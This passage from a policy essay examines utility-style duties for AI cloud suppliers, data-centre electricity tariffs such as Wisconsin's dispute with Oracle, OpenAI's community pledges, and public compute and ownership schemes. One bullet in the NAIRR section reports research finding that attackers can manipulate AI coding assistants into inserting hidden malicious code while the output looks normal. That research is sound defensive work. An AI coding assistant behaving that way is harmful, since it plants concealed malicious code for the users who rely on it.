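The duties would apply only to gatekeepers. A supplier would count as one if many products depended on its service and could not easily switch, if close substitutes had been worse for some time, and if it also sold major products that competed with its customers'. Besanson and Celani set no figure for how many products must depend on a supplier, so companies would probably dispute the threshold in court.

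Microsoft is a useful example because it sells access to AI models through its cloud and also sells its own assistant, Copilot. Suppose a start-up builds a rival assistant on Microsoft's cloud. Copilot completes 95% of its requests within 2 seconds, but the start-up's assistant needs 2.6 seconds to reach the same percentage. An auditor could proceed as follows:

1. Compare similar requests sent at the same time, in the same region and at the same contracted level of service.
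2. Subtract delays that have a good reason. If a security check on outside traffic takes 0.2 seconds, the start-up's figure falls to 2.4 seconds.
3. Calculate the remaining gap, which is 20%. Besanson and Celani suggest investigating gaps above 15% that last for a week.
4. Ask Microsoft for the cause. If Copilot's requests were going to the front of the queue, Microsoft would have to stop this and could face a penalty linked to its inference revenue.

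There is no evidence that Microsoft does this. The test is practical because the auditor doesn't need users' private data or the model. But a company that knew the threshold could keep its rivals 14% slower indefinitely. Besanson and Celani cite research suggesting that a dominant company may prefer its rivals "living but not thriving".

Scarcity is a harder problem. If Copilot and the start-up each need 700 chips and only 1,000 are available, putting them in the same queue does not determine how many each should get. Unlike a data file, a chip working at full capacity for one customer can't also work for another, although Wheeler groups computing capacity with data and algorithms as something people can share without using it up. A regulator would therefore need a rule for rationing chips, as American railway regulators did when freight cars were scarce.

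The proposal would also need new legislation in the United States. In 2004 the Supreme Court refused to use antitrust law to make the telephone company Verizon give rivals better access to its network. European officials are closer to having the necessary powers, because the Digital Markets Act already limits how gatekeepers may favour their own services.

### Where the railway analogy fails

A farmer in a small town with one railway had to use it, and there was usually too little traffic to support a second. A software company in the same town today can rent computing from a data centre a thousand miles away. The three largest cloud providers compete with one another, and all are adding capacity. The case for utility duties is therefore much weaker for most buyers of computing than it was for farmers in 1887.

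The comparison with railways is stronger where switching takes a long time or suppliers are few. Nvidia, with about 86% of the AI chip market, is closer to the single railway than any cloud provider is. The proposal in Neutral Inference would not cover Nvidia, because Nvidia's power comes from allocating scarce chips rather than from answering requests. A duty to allocate those chips on comparable terms would follow the 1887 law more closely.

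Opponents of such duties argue that they deter investment. For example, a company might build a $10 billion data centre only if it can earn a profit of at least $900 million a year. It expects $1 billion, including $200 million from giving its own products priority. A duty to treat rivals equally would cut the profit to $800 million, so the company would not build. The Supreme Court took this effect seriously in the Verizon case. The objection is weaker if the $200 million comes only from making rivals' products worse, since customers gain nothing from that. But the risk to investment is a reason to apply a duty only where customers lack alternatives. Electricity companies accept much broader duties partly because regulators let them recover their costs, and no AI company has that assurance.

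Regulated companies may also capture the regulator, so that it serves them instead of the public. In 1892 Richard Olney, a railway lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek the ICC's abolition. Olney expected the commission to satisfy the public's demand for supervision while growing friendlier to the railways as it aged. From 1935 the ICC also controlled entry into long-distance trucking, which protected existing firms from new competitors. Congress loosened those controls in 1980 and abolished the commission in 1995. A regulator that set the terms of access to AI models could likewise protect established developers.

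### How a data centre can raise other customers' bills

The comparison with a one-railway town fits electricity much better, because there the AI builders are the customers. The Public Service Commission of Wisconsin's *The Public Service Commission and Data Centers* says that utilities in the state must supply the data centres in their territories. Oracle and OpenAI therefore benefit from a duty to serve that they do not owe to their own customers.

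A large data centre may need new power plants, which utilities usually pay for over several decades. If a utility spends $6 billion on plants for one data centre and recovers the cost evenly over 30 years, $4 billion will still be unrecovered after ten years. If the data centre then closes, the regulator may let the utility collect the rest from its other customers. If there are a million of them, that would be $4,000 each before interest, minus whatever the utility could earn by selling the power elsewhere.

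Bills can also rise while the data centre is operating. Utilities often share the cost of new high-voltage lines among all their customers. In regions with wholesale markets, a surge in demand raises the price everyone pays for power. The independent monitor of PJM, the largest American grid operator, said data centres, including ones not yet built, were responsible for $9.3 billion of one year's charges for reserving generating capacity.

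A data centre can lower other customers' bills if it pays more than it costs to supply. A utility's existing lines and offices cost much the same with or without the data centre, and a large new customer can take on part of that cost.

### Wisconsin's tariff

ServerNews' *Энергетики требуют с Oracle $7 млрд залога, чтобы запитать ИИ ЦОД Stargate* (2026), citing the Financial Times, counts 24 American states that have responded with special tariffs for very large users. A tariff is the published set of prices and conditions on which a utility serves a class of customer. Most of these tariffs set a minimum contract length, a charge for leaving early and some form of collateral.

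Wisconsin's largest investor-owned utility, We Energies, applied for such a tariff in March 2025. It would cover Microsoft's data centres in Mount Pleasant and the Stargate campus in Port Washington, which Vantage is developing for Oracle and OpenAI. The Port Washington campus's first phase will need 1.3 gigawatts of generating capacity, enough for about a million homes. State law let the commission approve the tariff only if it would not harm the utility's shareholders or other customers.

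The commissioners approved it in April 2026 after making several changes, which they announced in the Public Service Commission of Wisconsin's *PSC Overhauls We Energies' Data Center Tariff* (2026):

- The tariff applies to customers using 100 megawatts or more, instead of 500.
- Contracts run for at least 15 years.
- Data centres pay the full cost of the power plants that serve them. The commission removed an option to pay only 75%.
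- The utility must report more about its agreements with these customers.

Data centre operators must also pay for plants built for them if they leave early, as The Monroe Times' *Wis regulators data centers must cover full cost of their energy needs* explains. An operator in financial trouble might be unable to pay, so the commission also tightened the collateral rules. Customers without a credit rating of at least A- must post cash or a letter of credit, which is a bank's promise to pay if the customer doesn't. The commission rejected We Energies' requests for a lower threshold and the freedom to waive the requirement.

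### Oracle's $7 billion

Stan (2026) reported in *Oracle faces a $7bn bill to power its Wisconsin AI hub* that Oracle's BBB rating was two steps too low and that the company estimated it might have to post $7 billion in collateral. The $7 billion is the amount at risk. Oracle put its cost, in bank fees, at over $100 million a year, which would be roughly 1.4% of the collateral, or 0.7% of the campus's reported $15 billion cost.

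The collateral could have been closer to $1 billion in another utility's territory, according to Latitude Media's *Does Oracle actually have a case against Wisconsin's data center rule*. Other utilities usually ask for some months or years of a customer's minimum bills, while Wisconsin bases the amount on the remaining value of the plants and lines that serve the customer, which is closer to what other customers could lose. Some demands elsewhere are even higher, and a one-gigawatt project in South Carolina could owe the utility Santee Cooper over $8.5 billion. Indiana and Ohio already used the rating threshold, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft had signed a settlement in Indiana that included it.

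In June We Energies and two developers asked the commission to reconsider, and Oracle sued. Oracle vice president Julia Robin argued that only a handful of companies in the world would be exempt, and that banks had given Oracle a $10 billion credit line without collateral. She also called it unrealistic to assume that Oracle could default suddenly and leave worthless infrastructure. An economist for the Citizens Utility Board, which represents customers, replied that We Energies was far smaller than those banks and lacked their expertise in judging technology companies, according to Global Trade Review's *Oracle battles US state authorities over data centre LC rules*.

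Robin's point about value is reasonable if one AI company fails, because the utility could use the plants for other customers, but it is weaker if AI companies fail together. Clean Wisconsin (2026), an environmental group, noted in its filing against the request that the data centres Wisconsin expects would add half or more to We Energies' existing system within five years. Few other buyers in the area could absorb that much power.

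Oracle's finances also weakened. Its shares fell by as much as 12% in one day in June, after the company reported that it had spent $23.7 billion more than it took in over the year. On 9 July the rating agency S&P cut its rating to BBB-, the lowest investment grade. The commission rejected the request for reconsideration that month, and in court it accused Oracle of seeking "one-off preferential terms of service". Congress had objected to similar preferences in 1887. Oracle dropped the suit on 17 August, and the rule stands (Kiefer, 2026, *Oracle Drops Lawsuit Opposing Wisconsin Data Center Credit Rules*).

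The dispute offers some evidence on both objections to utility duties. Oracle had said that the rules could push the project elsewhere (Kaeding (2026), in *Oracle Sues Wisconsin Regulators Over Data Center Financing Rules*). But Oracle stayed, and in October We Energies sought approval to supply the campus with nuclear power, a deal the utility says could save customers millions (Kiefer (2026), in *We Energies Makes Deal to Power Oracle Data Center with Nuclear Energy*). Oracle had already invested billions in the site, however, so the rules might still deter a company that hasn't yet chosen a state.

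The utility sided with its new customers, as one would expect of a company that earns a return on every plant it builds, but the regulator did not. Other commissions face the same pressure toward regulatory capture, and another utility has asked Wisconsin regulators for a tariff with a credit-rating threshold of BBB-, which Oracle would meet even after its downgrade.

Regulators also differ in how openly they decide. In December 2025, Michigan's commission approved electricity contracts for a data centre without a contested hearing, where opponents could have questioned witnesses. It found that the contracts would not raise other customers' costs, according to the Michigan Public Service Commission's *MPSC approves DTE Electric energy contracts for data center* (2025). The contracts include collateral and a charge for leaving early, but without a hearing, outsiders had less chance to test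 whether these were large enough.

### OpenAI's community commitments

On 5 November 2026 OpenAI promised to pay the full cost of electricity and related infrastructure at its future campuses. Deutscher (2026) reports in *OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy recommendations* that two days earlier Democrats had won both houses of Congress while backing curbs on data centre construction, and that voters had approved dozens of local measures against such projects.

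Each campus would have a "local compact" with the surrounding community. Some of its promises cover things that public bodies can already enforce.

| Subject | OpenAI's promise | What public bodies can enforce |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity costs | Pay the full cost of power and infrastructure | Prices and charges in an approved tariff |
| Cancelled projects | Financial assurances before major spending | Collateral of a set amount, which the utility can claim |
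| Demand at peak times | Reduce use when power is scarce | Cuts written into the supply contract |
| Water and noise | Water plans, published usage, yearly noise studies | State permits and local limits, where they exist |
| Secrecy | No non-disclosure agreements with officials, with exceptions | Public-records laws, also with exceptions |
| Jobs and local spending | Published forecasts and yearly reports | Conditions attached to tax relief |

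The promises go further than utility regulation in several areas. Wisconsin's commission has no authority over how a data centre operates, so it could not order a noise study or require a company to publish hiring figures. OpenAI has also turned one promise into a contract that lets Georgia Power cut deliveries to the planned campus in Effingham County by up to 1,000 megawatts when demand is high, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges to cover power costs at future US computing campuses* (2026).

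The main gap is that the promises cover future campuses OpenAI owns, but it leases most of its capacity. Slashdot's *OpenAI Responds to US Midterm Elections With New Commitment to Communities* (2026) quotes the announcement as applying to campuses that OpenAI "owns and operates". Vantage is building the Port Washington campus and SB Energy will own the one in Ohio, so neither appears to qualify. OpenAI made separate pledges for its Stargate sites in January and later for Ohio, but a tenant's promise does not bind the landlord or the company that buys the electricity. Oracle buys the electricity at Port Washington, and it spent the summer fighting a requirement for the kind of financial assurance OpenAI now promises.

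OpenAI has not said how large its assurances would be, and at Port Washington the choice of method alone could change the amount by about $6 billion. The exception for "competitively sensitive information" could also cover a great deal, including a customer's name.

OpenAI acknowledges that voluntary promises need legal backing. It has asked state commissions to require financial protection from all large electricity users, and has asked governments to recover tax relief from developers that break their commitments. Some of its other requests would benefit OpenAI directly, such as larger tax incentives for clean electricity and easier grid connections for campuses that can reduce their demand. Without waiting for new laws, a county can write the compact into the agreement it signs before construction, name the owner and the tenant as parties, and set a payment for each breach.

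## Public computing capacity and public ownership

Utility tariffs and local compacts set terms for infrastructure that companies own. A government can also provide public compute, which is computing capacity that a public body owns or pays for and allocates by public rules. It can buy shares in AI companies or take full control of frontier development.

| Form | Accountability | Safeguards | Market power |
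|---|---|---|---|
| Computing time for researchers | An agency must justify who gets time; AI companies answer to nobody new | Outsiders can test models and publish the results | Almost no effect |
| Publicly owned machines | Legislators and auditors can examine the spending | The owner can set rules on what users train | Some users gain an alternative to the big clouds, though the chips still come from a few suppliers |
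| Government shareholding | Officials gain a shareholder's rights, which may be few | None, unless the government bargains for them | The government profits from any market power the company has |
| Full public control | Officials answer for every decision, unless they classify the work | The government writes rules for itself | A public monopoly may replace several private rivals |

### Computing time for American researchers

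The main American programme is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which the National Science Foundation (NSF) launched as a pilot in January 2024. It had served about 900 research teams and educators by September 2026, when NSF awarded $35 million over five years for a permanent operations centre, according to Bruch's *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (2026). GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* shows that this money pays for running the programme, not for buying computers. NSF is offering about $100 million more for around ten state and regional hubs.

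NAIRR borrows most of its capacity from existing public supercomputers and from companies. The cloud firm Voltage Park, for example, promised to donate one million hours on Nvidia H100 chips to NSF, equivalent to about 114 chips running nonstop for a year.

Reviewers decide which projects get computing time through NAIRR. According to *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026), researchers must make their results open, and NAIRR publishes who received time and how much. No cloud provider publishes a comparable list of which customers got its scarce chips.

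The private partners create a possible conflict of interest, because a researcher may want to test the products of a company that donates computing time. NAIRR partly addresses this by letting applicants who want only government-funded machines keep their requests hidden from partners outside government (NAIRR Pilot, 2025). The protection is therefore limited to research that can run on those machines alone.

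Public capacity also depends on yearly budgets. NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) asks for $3.96 billion in discretionary funding, including $655 million for AI. That is 55% less than the $8.75 billion Congress gave the agency for 2026. ASME's *Trump Administration FY 2027 Budget Request Reiterates Proposals for Research Cuts* shows that the White House asked for about as little the year before and that Congress refused. Congress may well refuse again, but a laboratory director can't plan around that possibility the way OpenAI can plan around a 20-year lease.

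### NAIRR beside Stargate New Mexico

*The NAIRR Pilot*, an analysis by Georgetown University's research centre CSET, estimated that the pilot's computers were equivalent to about 5,000 H100s in April 2024. Epoch AI projects that Stargate New Mexico will have the equivalent of 5,104,000 H100s in late 2028, about 1,000 times the pilot's April 2024 computing capacity.

CSET seems to have measured the pilot's capacity against a slower version of the H100 than Epoch AI uses. Measured against the faster version, the pilot had the equivalent of about 3,800 chips, and the ratio is closer to 1,300. The pilot's figure is also old, and 87.5% of it came from Summit, a supercomputer that was due to retire in October 2024. Horizon, a newer public machine at the Texas Advanced Computing Center, was designed with about 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, or very roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. The campus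 would still have about 500 times as much capacity.

Researchers could use only part of the pilot's capacity, since the supercomputers are also used for other scientific work. CSET estimated the total allocated to AI projects at 3.2 × 10²⁴ operations. Stargate New Mexico could perform that many in under 11 minutes at the same numerical precision, with every chip running at full speed.

NSF could not close this gap by rearranging its priorities, because the campus's projected cost of $66.3 billion is more than seven times the agency's 2026 budget. The Energy Department, which runs the largest American public supercomputers, is a more likely builder. *President Releases FY 27 Budget Request*, a newsletter on federal research funding, reports a request of $1.2 billion for seven AI supercomputers at the Argonne and Oak Ridge laboratories. That is under 2% of the campus's projected cost.

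### Testing claims about frontier models

Outside researchers need computers of their own because checking a claim often means repeating the work. Suppose a company reports that a new training method makes its models more honest. To test this, a university team would have to train one model with the method and an otherwise identical one without it, then repeat the comparison several times to rule out luck.

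Studying how a model works internally takes less computing but a lot of memory. A model with 400 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, fills 800 gigabytes. An Nvidia H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes, so a research team needs at least ten to run any experiment. The team could instead pay to use a closed model over the internet, but then the developer sees the tests, can forbid some of them, and may withdraw the model before anyone can repeat the study.

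A small programme can do a lot of this work. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* describes several projects:

- The National Deep Inference Fabric, at Northeastern University, will let researchers around the country examine the internal computations of large language models.
- A team at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette tested whether an attacker could manipulate AI coding assistants into inserting hidden malicious code while their output looked normal. It found a new kind of attack.
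- Cornell researchers built KnotGym, a simulation in which models tie and untie knots. The models managed simple untying but did worse as the knots became more complex.

None of these teams needed computing capacity on the scale of the New Mexico campus. If a typical project uses eight chips for a month, Voltage Park's gift alone would cover about 170 projects.

Access to the models is the harder limit. NAIRR can supply chips, but it can't make OpenAI share the weights of a closed model, and the model with the largest confirmed role in the Hugging Face attack had never been released. METR saw internal material at Anthropic only because the company agreed. Public compute would do most for safety if outside testers also had a legal right to examine closed models, as the European Commission's AI Office already has. Without that right, academics will mostly study open models, and their findings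 may not apply to closed ones.

### Public machines in Europe, Britain and California

Other governments are buying hardware or investing in companies, and the sums vary enormously.

| Programme | Money | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI factories | About €10 billion for 2021–2027, including supercomputers | 19 sites selected by October 2025; the largest machine has about 24,000 Nvidia chips |
| EU AI gigafactories | €20 billion target, public and private | Up to five planned, with about 100,000 advanced chips each |
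| UK Sovereign AI Fund | £500 million, and £140 million added later in 2026 | Up to 1 million chip-hours for start-ups, on public supercomputers |
| CalCompute | None in the law that created it | None yet |

The EU's AI factories are public supercomputers with staff who help start-ups and researchers use them. The EU and its member states pay for the machines together, so they can decide who gets computing time and for what.

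The gigafactories would be only partly publicly funded. Under the Commission's plan, EU money covers at most 17% of the cost of the computing equipment, the host countries contribute at least as much, and companies are expected to provide most of the rest. Investors who pay for most of a site will want to sell most of its capacity. If each had 100,000 Blackwell chips, five gigafactories would provide about 1.25 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of what Epoch AI expects at Stargate New Mexico. That is enough to train a serious model but not to lead the field for long.

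Britain's Sovereign AI Fund, which opened in April 2026, works like a venture capital firm. It usually invests between £1 million and £10 million in a British AI company, and it had bought stakes in four by July. One was Isomorphic Labs, a drug discovery company that belongs to Google's parent, Alphabet, so the fund does not always support an alternative to the largest technology companies. The fund's original budget of £500 million is about 1% of the projected cost of Stargate New Mexico. That is enough to help a promising start-up survive, but too little to end British companies' dependence on American cloud providers.

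CalCompute is a proposed public computing cluster in California, preferably at the University of California. SB 53, the law that regulates frontier developers, also created a consortium to design the cluster and set a deadline of January 2027 for a report. Even the planning can go ahead only if the legislature later appropriates money for it.

These public supercomputers give some researchers and start-ups an alternative to Amazon, Microsoft and Google. But most of the machines run on Nvidia's chips, so building more of them adds to the demand that makes Nvidia so profitable.

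### The case for public AI

Advocates of public AI want governments to supply models and services as well as chips. In a 2024 white paper, the Public AI Network, a coalition of researchers and campaigners, argued that everyone should be able to use such a system, that the public should have the final say over it, and that its foundations should stay public permanently, so that no later owner can close them off. The internet's protocols met the third test, unlike the NSFNET backbone.

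The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a research centre at Vanderbilt University, makes the argument from national security. Its paper by Ganesh Sitaraman and Alex Pascal, also from 2024, runs roughly as follows:

1. The government increasingly needs AI for defence and public services, and a few companies control the models and the computing.
2. A government that can't build AI itself has to accept those companies' terms, and has to rely on them to explain the risks.
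3. Its own engineers and machines would give it an alternative supplier and the expertise to regulate the private ones.
4. Private AI companies would continue, under rules like those for public utilities.

The third step is the most persuasive, because it doesn't require the government to outpace private companies. A public laboratory that trains a decent model learns what training costs and which safety measures are practical, so it can tell when a company is exaggerating.

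Switzerland has shown that public institutions can build a large language model. In September 2025 two federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, with open weights, data and training methods. Apertus is useful and anyone can inspect it, but it was not a frontier model, even when it was released. The larger version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so by the usual estimate its training took 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, or about 6 × 10²⁴, operations. That is below the threshold for the EU's stricter duties and about a sixteenth of California's threshold.

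The United States is funding a similar project. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, is developing fully open models for scientists with $75 million from the National Science Foundation and $77 million from Nvidia. Nvidia, the dominant chip supplier, is therefore paying for slightly more than half of a public alternative to closed models.

### Lockwood's critique

Glenn Lockwood, an engineer who worked on supercomputers at a US national laboratory and then at Microsoft, thinks the advocates badly underestimate the job. His objections, in a blog post about the Vanderbilt paper, are mainly practical. Government laboratories take years to specify and buy a machine, while AI companies order new hardware as soon as it is available. The laboratories also pay much less than the companies that compete for the same engineers. And scientific supercomputers are built and run differently from the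 systems that train frontier models, so experience with one transfers only partly to the other.

NAIRR's record supports him on speed. Its task force dates from 2020, its pilot from 2024 and its permanent operations centre from September 2026. Stargate's Abilene campus took about two and a half years to go from bare land to eight working buildings. Summit supplied most of the NAIRR pilot's capacity and was retired months later, which also shows how quickly public hardware can go out of date.

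Part of the delay comes from the procedures that make public spending accountable, such as open bidding, published criteria and votes on the money. ARPANET's managers moved fast because Congress let them spend small sums with little supervision, and no legislature would allow that for $66 billion. Lockwood's critique is therefore strong against a public project that tries to match OpenAI, but much weaker against one that aims to stay a few years behind and publish everything, since an auditor doesn't need the newest machine.

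### Belfield's allied project

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge proposes that the United States and its allies train frontier models together in a public-private partnership. Belfield doesn't think it is enough for public projects to stay behind the frontier. The partners would begin with a pilot project, increase investment if it worked, bring in the remaining frontier projects, and finally seek agreements with adversaries.

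Belfield expected that by 2030 a frontier training run could need tens of millions of H100-equivalents and 5 gigawatts of power, which almost no company could afford alone. If only a handful of giant projects are possible, the choice is between projects led by big technology companies, single nations or an alliance. Belfield thinks an alliance could be the most legitimate and secure of the three, and the least prone to misuse.

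Access to chips would be the incentive to join. Many steps in chip production involve only one to three companies, whereas each of the nuclear-related goods that governments already control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. The allies could therefore refuse chips to anyone who did not accept the rules.

Belfield acknowledges that the proposal depends on larger training runs continuing to produce better models. It also depends on companies being unable to pay, but their leases and spending plans in 2026 show that they now can.

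One advantage of an alliance over a national programme is that each government could demand explanations from the others. But merging all frontier projects into one would remove the competitors who now keep prices down and expose one another's failures. An attack like the one on Hugging Face might never become public if it happened inside a single project with extensive security controls.

### Would the US government own part of OpenAI?

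Shareholding is the form of public ownership closest to happening in the United States. The government owns 10% of Intel and has bought stakes in several mining companies that supply materials for electronics. On 5 June 2026, President Trump said it might also take stakes in leading AI companies, naming OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) describes a proposed "Public Wealth Fund" to which OpenAI would donate shares. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to go further.

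In early July, the Financial Times reported that Sam Altman was floating the idea that each leading AI company should give 5% of its equity to a US sovereign fund (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). A few days later, PYMNTS reported that Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a stake (*Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm*, 2026). The idea was still under discussion at that point, and the government's holdings did not include a frontier laboratory. None of the five share classes in Anthropic's October filing is reserved for the government.

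A 5% stake would give a government money but very little control. In OpenAI, it would be worth $25 billion at the company's October 2025 valuation of $500 billion, and it would exceed the 2% needed to sue over the company's public purpose. But the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders would keep their voting power. A government that wanted safer models would do better to ask for something specific in return for accepting the shares, such as a right to inspect unreleased models.

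### The state as owner and regulator

The usual objection to these shareholdings is that the government would be regulating a company it profits from, a conflict raised in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026). If officials delayed a dangerous model and OpenAI lost a tenth of its value, the public's $25 billion stake would shrink by $2.5 billion. The Justice Department would face a similar problem in a competition case, because high prices raise the value of the shares.

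The government already has this conflict of interest in part, because it taxes corporate profits at 21% and would gain far more from a profitable OpenAI through taxes than through a 5% stake. But it collects taxes from whichever company succeeds, while owning shares gives it a reason to favour the companies in which it holds them over newcomers. Taking 5% of every leading laboratory would reduce favouritism among them, but it would also give the government an interest in protecting the whole group from outsiders and price wars.

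Britain has a small-scale version of this problem. The government owns the Sovereign AI Fund and also proposes copyright laws, and representatives of the country's creative industries worry that the fund may back companies that train models on copyrighted work without permission.

The other objection is that public ownership moves concentrated power to the state instead of dispersing it. This hardly applies to NAIRR, which spreads power more widely by giving small amounts of computing to hundreds of teams, but it is a serious objection to full public control. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Defense Department use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the department responded by declaring the company a supply-chain risk. As a private company, Anthropic could refuse and go to court despite heavy pressure. The managers of a government laboratory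 could have resigned, but their successors would have received the same order.

Supporters of public control can point out that voters can remove a government but not Anthropic's founders. However, elections are a slow check on a technology that changes every few months, and they work only if voters know what the government is doing. A public laboratory would need published rules, outside auditors and a regulator that its managers could not overrule. The same precautions would help with government shareholdings. Congress could put the shares in a separate fund without voting rights and bar the fund's staff from contact with the agencies that regulate AI, although the president might still appoint the heads of both the fund and the agencies.
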